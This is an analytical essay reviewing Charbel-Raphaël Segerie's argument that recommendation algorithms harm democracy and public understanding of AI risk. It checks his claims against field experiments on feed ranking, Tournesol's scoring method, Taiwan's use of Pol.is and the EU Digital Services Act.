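# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's "Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?"

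## What does the post argue?

"Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?" is a short essay that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, published on 23 October 2024. He argues that the algorithms choosing what people see online seriously damage society, that too few people work on improving them, and that people worried about advanced AI have a reason to care. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about the dangers of AI, and on the EA Forum, the message board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good.

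The LessWrong version drew a modest response, with 41 points from readers' votes and 17 comments by April 2025. Segerie's 2023 critique of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, had 329 points and 90 comments. Segerie teaches a master's course on AI safety and is executive director of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which he announced on LessWrong two months after the essay. Recommendation algorithms are not his specialty, and he wrote that he was "still a bit new to this topic" and might be wrong in important ways. He thanked Lê Nguyên Hoang for comments and contributions. Hoang co-founded Tournesol, one of the essay's main examples of a better approach, a non-profit that recommends YouTube videos based on its contributors' judgments.

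### How a feed ranks posts

Segerie's "recommendation AI" is what most researchers call a recommender system, software that picks and orders a few items for a user from a very large pool. Such systems produce YouTube's suggested videos and the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter). Segerie observes that typing on a phone is a nuisance, so people scroll and swipe, and the software chooses most of what they see. Most feeds predict and try to increase engagement, which is user activity that a platform can measure, such as clicks, comments, shares and watch time.

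His case depends on engagement being a poor guide to what is good for people, but he doesn't explain how a feed turns engagement into an order of posts. The basic method is fairly simple, and X (2026) describes its own version in the documentation that accompanies its code. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model then looks at what the user has liked, replied to and shared before. For each candidate it estimates the probability that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

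score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top, after a few adjustments, such as a penalty that stops one author from filling the feed. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that would probably annoy the user ranks lower.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose a feed ranks two posts by predicting only two actions, likes and comments.

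| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

If likes and comments count equally, the calm post scores higher. If the company counts a comment fifteen times as much as a like, the angry post wins by a wide margin, even though the users are the same and still like the calm post twice as often.

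We can add a third prediction, the chance that the user, thinking it over the next day, would be glad to have seen the post. If this is 0.30 for the calm post and 0.05 for the angry one, and it has a weight of 2, the calm post scores 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 and the angry post 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75, so the calm post ranks first again. This requires a weight above 1.6. With a weight of 1, the angry post would still rank first, at 0.70 against 0.55. The drawback for the platform is that the top post now has a 1% chance of drawing a comment, down from 4%.

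A ratio of fifteen to one is plausible. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. That made a reply worth 54 likes. In August 2026, X released a much fuller set of code, this time including the weights on each signal, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A blogger who examined that release in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, a ratio of ten to one. The weights had changed by December 2026, according to Mick's reading in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, with a like at 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" at 55.72, up from 43.2 in August.

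It's easy to misread these ratios. When people noticed that a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, the claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains why this is wrong: the weights multiply the predicted behaviour of one particular viewer, and the formula doesn't count up the likes or reports a post already has. Replies and reports are also much rarer than likes, so they need bigger weights to affect the score at all. A large weight on replies is therefore not proof that a company set out to reward arguments. (Several commenters on Slashdot raised a different worry, which is that outsiders have no way to confirm that the published code is the code X actually runs.)

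The choice of which actions to predict matters too. The 2023 formula apparently ignored how long a user would pause over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* approves of this because people pause over trashy content they would never share. X's current model does predict pauses, and Elon Musk, who owns X, has since said that the company is developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Someone may finish a long article because they valued it or just because it was hard to look away, and measuring reading time doesn't show which.

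### The 70% figure

As his main evidence of how far recommender systems reach, Segerie cites YouTube's 2017 estimate that its recommendations accounted for 70% of the billion hours of video people watched there.

That sentence joins two separate announcements. The figure of a billion hours a day dates from February 2017, when Weiss (2017) covered it for the trade site Tubefilter. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, gave the 70% figure on 10 January 2018, on a panel at the CES technology show in Las Vegas. CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018) first printed it as 75% and corrected it the same day to "more than 70 percent", but the copy in CBS News' *CES* (2018) still has the uncorrected 75%. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) repeated the corrected figure the next day, and Quartz's *YouTube's recommendations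 drive 70% of what we watch* put it next to the billion hours, much as Segerie does.

So the figure was nearly seven years old when he used it, and it is nearly nine years old now. It was also a company executive's boast about his own product, and CNET's report doesn't explain what YouTube counted as recommendation-driven viewing. Some people who clicked on a suggested video would have searched for it anyway. The figure does support the claim that recommendations were the main way people got to videos on YouTube in early 2018. That is good evidence of reach, but not of whether the videos harmed anyone.

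### Four harms, and what they have to do with AI

The body of the essay lists four harms. After each one, Segerie asks why it matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Segerie starts with democracy. Provocative posts draw comments, so feeds built on engagement show them to more people, and users keep seeing material that adds to their contempt for the other side. One form this can take is affective polarization, political scientists' term for the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Citing the Facebook Files, a leak of internal company documents, Segerie adds that politicians notice what spreads and take more extreme positions to stay visible. He also points to reports that date a worldwide decline of democracy from around 2012, when social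 media use took off, though he concedes that direct causality is hard to establish. He does not want democracy to get any worse in the United States and other countries that are moving towards AGI.

Segerie next argues that feeds can contribute to conflict by amplifying hate speech and incitement. His main example is Facebook's role in Myanmar during the mass killing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. He also briefly cites the Capitol riot, far-right mobilizations in Europe, and the wars in Ukraine and Lebanon, though he offers no link between the wars and recommender systems beyond the timing. He connects conflict to AI by arguing that international tension could make an AI race between countries more likely.

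The third harm is "mute news", meaning important topics that get little attention because feeds favour other content. Segerie's example is a report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, which came out at the same time as the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain and, he says, got no visibility as a result. He thinks something similar happened with AI, where excitement about ChatGPT and AI-made images spread much further than discussion of the risks. Most people and policymakers know little about those risks, which he calls "a huge bottleneck". This is his most direct link to AI safety, since giving the risks more room in feeds would address the bottleneck itself.

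The last issue Segerie raises is manipulation by malicious actors. Someone with many fake accounts can give propaganda an early burst of likes and shares. The ranking model treats the burst as real interest and shows the post to more people, some of whom then genuinely engage with it. AI researchers would call this a poisoning attack, because the attacker corrupts the data that the system learns from. Segerie cites pro-Russian networks documented by the French agency Viginum, and several firms that sell disinformation as a service. On the link to AI, he writes, "I don't think this point is that important for AGI safety." He adds that he might be wrong, and on his own premises he may well be. If propaganda networks can shift what voters believe or stir up hatred between countries, they weaken democracy and worsen conflict, and he has just said that both democracy and conflict matter for AI.

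Segerie connects the items on the list in a footnote. He argues that bad recommendations lead to bad "epistemics" (the ways in which a society forms its beliefs), which lead to misinformed and misaligned politicians, who make catastrophic decisions about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. He therefore says one could call recommender systems an "existential risk amplifier". On this view, a feed would make people worse at handling threats to humanity's survival, though it wouldn't be such a threat by itself.

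Each step in the chain is a separate claim that could be wrong on its own. Nearly all of the essay is about the first step, from recommendations to the quality of public information. Segerie writes much less about how a confused public produces worse politicians, and almost nothing about how politicians make decisions about AI, though they also get advice outside their feeds from officials, scientists, companies and lobbyists. Segerie calls the chain "one possible" route, and the essay supports little more than that.

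### Preference and volition

Calling some news "mute" assumes that somebody can judge what is important, and Segerie acknowledges this problem. In another footnote, he writes that a libertarian might reply that what matters is whatever people choose to watch. He answers by distinguishing preference, which is what a person chooses in the moment, from volition, which is what the same person would choose on reflection. A good recommender would serve volition, and if people still want fast food after thinking about it, "then so be it". The extra term in the invented example above is a crude attempt to measure volition. Serving volition is also the core of recommender alignment, which means making recommendations serve what users, or society, would want on reflection and not only what draws engagement.

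There is some evidence that recommendation algorithms can favor posts that conflict with users' values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values, using a standard psychological scale of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They then compared each person's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the person chose, with the "For You" feed that X's algorithm assembles. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they clashed with the user's values than if they matched them. The researchers think this happens because people reply to posts that make them angry, and the algorithm responds to those replies by showing them more such posts.

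People also seem able to steer a feed towards their values when given the controls. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 participants in which users set weights on the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Neither study measures volition exactly, since a person can prize harmony on a questionnaire and still be glad, on reflection, to have read an infuriating article. Epstein also warns, in the Stanford HAI article, that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that only echo a user's tastes. One alternative the researchers mention is to favour posts that people on opposing political sides both find valuable, often known as bridging content.

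The distinction also creates a problem for Segerie's own example. Plenty of football fans, after careful thought, would still rather read about Messi than about the IPCC. Their feed meets the standard of volition, yet the climate report still doesn't reach them. To object to that, he needs a second standard, such as what a society has to know to govern itself. Somebody would then have to decide what that includes, a question he leaves open.

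### His objections to himself

As remedies, Segerie mostly points to existing efforts: Tournesol, Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy, and European laws such as the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems. He then considers three reasons why we might not be dropping the ball. They overlap with the tests effective altruists use to compare causes, which are scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how far extra work would help).

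Segerie first asks whether better content necessarily reduces engagement. If it does, companies will resist, and the problem becomes much less tractable. He says he isn't sure, and offers Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel of animated science videos, as proof that content can be both very engaging and mostly sound. The example shows that the combination is possible, but not that a whole platform could rank for soundness without losing viewers. The arithmetic above suggests that there would usually be some loss, at least in the short run.

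Segerie doesn't think good research on recommender systems has reached saturation, even though many people talk about fake news and social media. The only non-profit he knew of working on YouTube's algorithm was Tournesol, though he says in a footnote that the Mozilla Foundation might also count.

Segerie concedes that the problem of recommendation AIs may be less urgent than threats to human survival. The answer depends largely on a person's AI timelines, meaning how many years they think remain before AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Segerie thinks that if superintelligence is more than ten years away, there might be time for better recommendations to change society. He adds that even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% should care what society is like in the other 80% of cases.

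His verdict is as hedged as the rest of the essay: he is "tempted to say that yes, we are probably dropping the ball."

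## Do recommendation algorithms cause the harms it describes?

Segerie's evidence is mostly about what feeds promote, with much less about how this affects readers. Researchers have tested those effects directly in several large field experiments, all on Americans. Some found that ranking can slightly shift how people feel about their political opponents. There is much less evidence for the other three harms.

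### The essay's own evidence

Segerie relies on the Facebook Files for the claim that Facebook's 2018 ranking changes favoured divisive posts. A footnote quotes someone describing the result, who says that what gets the most comments is "really divisive, outrageous stuff". We would expect that from a formula that weights comments heavily. But this is evidence about what Facebook showed people, not about whether those people came to dislike their opponents more.

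As evidence that democracy is declining, Segerie cites reports by V-Dem, a research institute that scores countries on how democratic they are, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that does similar work. A worldwide downturn from around 2012 is consistent with social media having caused the damage, but also with many other explanations, including the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Social media was also widely used in Taiwan, which Segerie praises for greatly improving its democracy over the following decade.

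Even if social media increases polarization, ranking might not be the cause. One of Segerie's footnotes quotes a paper that models how polarization spreads. In the model, people who deal mostly with their neighbours end up with disagreements that cut across each other, so someone who opposes you on guns may be your ally on schools. Once people interact with distant strangers, the disagreements line up by party. The quoted passage attributes this change to contact beyond one's locality and doesn't mention ranking. If the passage is right, a feed full of distant strangers could polarize people even without an algorithm.

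On Myanmar, Segerie cites Amnesty International's finding that Facebook's systems sometimes promoted hate speech against the Rohingya as well as failing to stop it. The passage he quotes describes Facebook's incentives: inflammatory posts keep people on the site, and the longer they stay, the more Facebook earns from advertising. This supports the claim that Facebook contributed to the violence. How much it contributed is very hard to say, because nobody can observe Myanmar in the same years without Facebook, and the army that drove out more than 700,000 people had its own motives.

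His example of mute news is weaker. Segerie gives no figures for how many people saw the IPCC report or the news about Messi. Taken literally, his claim that the report got "no visibility" is wrong, since news organizations around the world covered it in August 2021. And if football did crowd out climate science that week, recommendation algorithms may not be the reason, since newspaper editors were putting football ahead of climate science long before feeds existed.

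The inference about fake accounts doesn't work either. Segerie reports that Facebook has removed 30 billion of them and concludes that most accounts on many platforms are probably fake. But removals add up over the years, while the share of accounts that are fake depends on how many exist at one time. Suppose the removals took five years, or about 16 million a day, on a site with three billion real users. If fake accounts lasted one day on average before removal, about 16 million would exist at any moment, or half a percent of all accounts. If they lasted 100 days, there would be 1.6 billion, about a third of the total. We can't tell from the number of removals which of these is closer, or how many fake accounts Facebook missed.

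### The 2020 election studies

Experiments that change the ranking for randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else give better evidence of what ranking does. Academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran one during the 2020 US presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how they moved some users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their affective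 polarization and political knowledge did not change measurably.

The same team also removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds, as Guess, Malhotra and colleagues report in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023). Resharing is how posts go viral, so this was a fair test of the idea that virality divides people. Again, polarization did not change significantly, but these users saw less political news and ended up knowing less about current events. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshares spread some misinformation, but that more of them come from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

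Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the theory that people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months they pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, which cut such posts from 54% of what people saw to 36%. Among 23,377 users, this had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

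These results are strong evidence that adjusting Facebook's feed for three months in 2020 would not have made American voters much less polarized. They are weaker evidence that the feed had never polarized anyone, because, as Nyhan and colleagues note, their design can't capture effects that build up over years. Another problem is that the chronological-feed experiment used a comparison group whose algorithmic feed carried less misinformation than usual. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) show in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this reduced misinformation for the people still using the algorithm.

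Meta could not block the results, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. But the project's independent evaluator still called the arrangement "independence by permission" (UTS, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, 2026). Facebook has also changed since then, with Meta ending third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

### Two experiments on X

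Later researchers found ways to work without a platform's permission. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

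Switching the algorithm on changed people's political opinions. Of the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect among the 3,759 people who started on it. Affective polarization did not change in either group.

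Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because of whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users began following those activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds even without the algorithm. This might explain why the Meta experiments, which switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it, found no effect. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed may simply react differently. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

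The experiment only partly supports Segerie's argument. It shows that a feed can change political opinions, which is the kind of power he worries about. But the opinions moved in one direction, towards conservative priorities, and the two sides did not grow more hostile to each other. Such a shift isn't in itself a deterioration of democracy, and its direction may depend on who owns the platform.

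*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted hostile political posts directly. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered X's feed before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

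The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. For one group, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them. For another, it added hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study. They rated supporters of the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings rose by 2.11 degrees with fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 with more.

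Both estimates are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But feelings moved in opposite directions when the researchers pushed the feed in opposite directions, which makes a fluke less likely. They took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long the change lasted. They also included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Other platforms may differ too. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, quotes two other researchers who warn that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

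The focus on hostility may explain why this experiment changed people's feelings when the earlier one on like-minded sources did not. Nyhan and colleagues changed which sources people saw posts from, and uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what they saw. The two teams defined bad content differently, but Piccardi and colleagues clearly removed much more of it from view.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

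Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the browser-extension method on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, and changed the treatment groups' desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization index (standard deviations) |
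| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
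| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

The researchers had planned in advance to pool all five rankings. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change that would move someone in the middle of the range past about one in every hundred people. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side.

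Even this small result needs some caution. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, and the polarization result is significant at the 5% level, so chance may have contributed to it. About 17,000 people installed the extension and only 3,739 answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts skewed the comparison. In the result's favour, all five estimates point the same way, and the overall effect is about as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

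Both teams compare their results with the long-run trend. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a drop of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound more impressive than it is, because it suggests that the gains would keep adding up. Stray and colleagues think users had probably finished adjusting to the new feeds by the end of the experiment. If so, running it for another six months would not produce a further drop of the same size.

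### Does better content cost engagement?

Segerie was unsure whether better content has to reduce engagement. It seems to depend on the change. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm. With the five alternative rankings, they spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking apparently wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, so a better feed doesn't always reduce engagement.

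Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement either. But people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and a larger study might confirm a small drop in engagement. Even a small drop could matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, since it makes money by showing them ads while they use the platform.

A more surprising problem is that people given the new rankings in the experiment by Stray and colleagues reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The drop was clearest for Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, one of which was also one of the two rankings that significantly reduced polarization. Segerie's ideal feed is one that people would choose on reflection. They might still choose the new feed on reflection after a less enjoyable fortnight, but this result doesn't suggest that they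 would.

### What tests on individuals miss

All these experiments compare individuals, so they can't detect harms that reach everyone at once. Suppose politicians learn to be nasty because feeds are ranked by engagement, and this makes every American ten degrees colder towards the other party. A researcher then gives a thousand people a gentler feed and compares them with people who keep the old one. The politicians don't change, because those thousand people are a tiny part of their audience. The participants still see the politicians on television and hear about them from friends who have the old feed. Both groups therefore remain about ten degrees colder than they would otherwise be. That shift cancels out when the researcher compares the groups' averages, leaving only the direct effect of seeing different posts.

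Segerie's claim that politicians became more extreme to stay visible on Facebook describes a harm of this kind. Stray and colleagues expect changing the feed for everyone to have a larger effect than they measured. People who are less polarized share less polarizing material with their friends, and creators might write more constructive posts if those posts reached more people. The extension also didn't work on phones, where most social media use happens.

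They may be right, but an effect that an experiment can't detect could just as well be zero as ten degrees. Politicians have other reasons to be nasty, such as primary elections and cable news, and might stay nasty even if the ranking changed. Creators could also learn to game a ranking that rewards "bridging", much as they now chase comments. A platform could test this by changing its ranking in some whole regions or countries and not in others, then comparing what politicians and publishers post as well as what users think, which none of these experiments did.

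### The four harms

**Democracy.** Feeds that show people more partisan hostility probably make them a little colder towards the other side, at least for a while. It's less clear how much this damages democracy, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic norms. The measured effects are far too small to explain a worldwide decline in democracy, so that part of Segerie's claim depends on society-wide effects that nobody has measured well.

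**Conflict.** Facebook's ranking plausibly made the violence in Myanmar worse, and even a small contribution to killing on that scale would matter a great deal. The five alternative rankings had no significant effect on Americans' support for partisan violence. That is mildly reassuring about the United States, but it is very little evidence about a country where an army is already driving out a minority. Segerie has no real evidence that recommendation algorithms contributed to the wars in Ukraine and Lebanon.

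**Mute news.** Better evidence is available for this claim than Segerie's Messi story. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organizations made up about 27% of X's chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one, while entertainment rose from 42% to 52%. Political posts overall became slightly more common, with more from activists and fewer from news outlets. It is uncertain whether seeing less news leaves people less informed. People lost news knowledge when Facebook removed reshares, but they didn't measurably gain any when Add News filled up to 15% of their feeds with news. Those tests measured general news knowledge, and a feed might still teach people more about an unfamiliar subject such as AI risk.

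**Manipulation.** Propaganda networks try to exploit recommender systems, but we don't know how many minds they change. The nearest experimental evidence concerns political advertising. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political ads from the feeds of some of their roughly 63,000 participants for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Ads are an imperfect stand-in for propaganda, because most presidential ads went to the parties' own supporters and because fake accounts can pass for ordinary people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a campaign works just because many people see it.

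## Is the problem neglected, and can outsiders fix it?

Segerie's claim that the problem is neglected is more accurate for YouTube than for recommender systems in general. Many academics, campaigners and regulators were already working on feeds when he wrote, and more have joined them since. But few people outside the company were trying to build a better way to recommend YouTube videos. Outsiders' strongest tool is European law. By early November 2026, it had led to several accusations over social media feeds, but no fine for how a feed ranks posts.

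### Who works on recommender systems

Segerie claimed that only Tournesol was working on YouTube's algorithm, with the possible exception of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla had collected stories from people who regretted watching videos that YouTube recommended. In 2022 it tested YouTube's controls with nearly 23,000 volunteers and found that pressing "dislike" or "not interested" cut unwanted recommendations by only about 12%. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", cut them by less than half.

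Segerie was probably close to right if working on the algorithm means building an alternative to it. If it also includes auditing, Tournesol was not the only group doing it, at least until recently. His claim became more accurate soon after he made it, because the Mozilla Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division in November 2024.

Segerie's broader claim, that there is room for more good research on recommender systems, is hard to refute, but several people and organizations already work on the problem. Jonathan Stray, who led the experiment with five alternative rankings, works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a well-known AI safety group. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon urged effective altruists to take up the problem, on the same forum where Segerie posted. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organization, has worked on it for years. *Reclaiming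 the Algorithm*, by its co-founder Szymielewicz, describes a 2019 manifesto, lobbying over the DSA in 2021, and a task force that now monitors how platforms comply. Amnesty International has run two major studies of TikTok's feed, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026).

Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, has since published a design sketch for "aligned recommender systems". These would optimize for content that users still endorse days or weeks after seeing it, which is close to Segerie's idea of volition. Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, thinks the sketch is technically sound but lacks detail about who would pay for such a system. He once built a fairly simple recommender for a job site that worked so well it drew users away from the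 site's paid search page, costing his employer thousands of dollars a day. He credits the incentives more than the algorithm, since employers and job seekers both wanted good matches. Advertisers on Instagram have no similar interest in whether users later value what they saw.

Most people in this field study companies' feeds or pressure the companies. Tournesol is unusual because it produces its own recommendations.

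### How Tournesol scores videos

A Tournesol contributor compares two YouTube videos by moving a slider towards the one they think more people should see. They can also compare the videos on narrower criteria, such as reliability and clarity. Tournesol's software then has to combine these judgments into one score per video, even though contributors have watched different videos and some contributors may be fake.

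The software starts by deciding how far to trust each account. Anyone can open a thousand accounts, so giving every account an equal vote would let whoever did so control the results. Accounts with an email address from a trusted institution start with some trust, and their owners can vouch for other people. The software limits how much trust anyone can pass on, so fake accounts gain little by vouching for each other. Untrusted accounts still have some influence, but the software limits their combined weight on each video.

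The next step is to work out a set of personal scores for each contributor. Tournesol adapts the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking things from paired comparisons. In its original form, the model says that someone who gives video A a score of a and video B a score of b will prefer A with this probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, there is a 73% chance of preferring A, and if it is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. The software finds the scores that best fit the choices. Tournesol's version also uses how far the contributor moved the slider. If Alice puts A far above B, and B slightly above C, the software scores all three, even though she never compared A with C.

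People use sliders differently, and some always push them to the end. To make scores comparable, the software stretches or shifts each person's scores based on videos that several contributors have scored.

Finally, it combines the personal scores. A plain average would be a gift to an attacker, who could submit one absurdly low score and drag a video down. Tournesol uses a relative of the median instead. In a simplified version, the video's score is the number s that minimizes

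s² / (2L) + Σ wᵢ |s − xᵢ|

where xᵢ is a contributor's personal score, wᵢ is the weight of that contributor's account, and L sets how much influence a unit of weight can have. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and the second pulls it towards the contributors' scores. Adding an account with weight w can move the result by at most L × w, however extreme its score.

Suppose L is 0.1 and ten trusted people, each with a weight of 1, give a video a score of 2. The video gets 1.0, because ten people are too few to raise it to 2. An attacker then adds 100 fake accounts, each with a weight of 0.01 and a score of −1,000. A plain average of all 110 scores would be about −909, but Tournesol's score would fall only from 1.0 to 0.9.

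This protects well against fake accounts, but it doesn't correct for real contributors who are unlike the wider public. Commenters on Segerie's essay described Tournesol's community as largely French, and one thought the site was not yet mature for videos in other languages. So whoever happens to volunteer decides what society needs to know. Comparing videos by hand is also slow, while people upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute. alenoach, a LessWrong commenter, observed that Tournesol had some audience and fairly mature software but seemed to struggle to grow.

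### Pol.is and Taiwan

Segerie's other example of a better approach is Taiwan, particularly its use of Pol.is, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which makes it harder to start a fight.

Pol.is puts the votes in a large table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most (a technique called principal component analysis) and uses them to place everyone on a map. People who vote alike end up close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. To find common ground, Pol.is estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Here is an invented example with two groups:

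| | Group A (80 people) agrees | Group B (20 people) agrees | Everyone agrees | Product of the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote, but Statement 2 ranks much higher on Pol.is because both groups accept it. (The real formula includes a small correction for groups that have cast few votes.) A feed that favours bridging content applies much the same idea to posts.

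Taiwan's best-known use of Pol.is was a 2015 consultation on Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company but found points both sides accepted, and the government drew on these when it wrote its rules. Segerie goes much further, saying Taiwan is the only country whose democracy has improved drastically over the last decade. He calls this "arguably a strong evidence" that digital democracy is tractable and extremely effective.

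Taiwan's democracy did improve, but so did others. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, raised The Gambia's score from 20 to 41 out of 100 in one year after the country's longtime ruler lost the 2016 election and left. Armenia also became considerably freer after its 2018 revolution.

The timing of Taiwan's improvement fits poorly with the claim about digital tools. Segerie's description of Taiwan as a former "flawed democracy" matches the categories of the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Taiwan's score barely changed between 2014 (7.65) and 2019 (7.73), when its digital experiments were getting most of their attention. It jumped to 8.94 in 2020, making Taiwan a "full democracy", and had slipped to 8.78 by 2024. The tools may have had a delayed effect, but one country with no comparison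 can't show that, and the mass protests of 2014 changed Taiwan's politics in many other ways.

A bigger problem with using Taiwan as a model for feeds is that Pol.is is a consultation tool. Taiwanese people kept using Facebook and YouTube with the companies' own rankings, so if digital democracy did transform the country, it did so without fixing the feeds.

### What European law requires

The DSA can regulate the feeds themselves. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include all the large social networks. Cooper and Chapman's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* sets out the parts that matter most for recommender systems. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their ranking (Article 27) and must not use deceptive or manipulative interfaces (Article 25). The largest ones must also offer at least one feed that doesn't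 rely on profiling the user (Article 38), and must assess and reduce risks, including harm to elections and to users' mental health (Articles 34 and 35).

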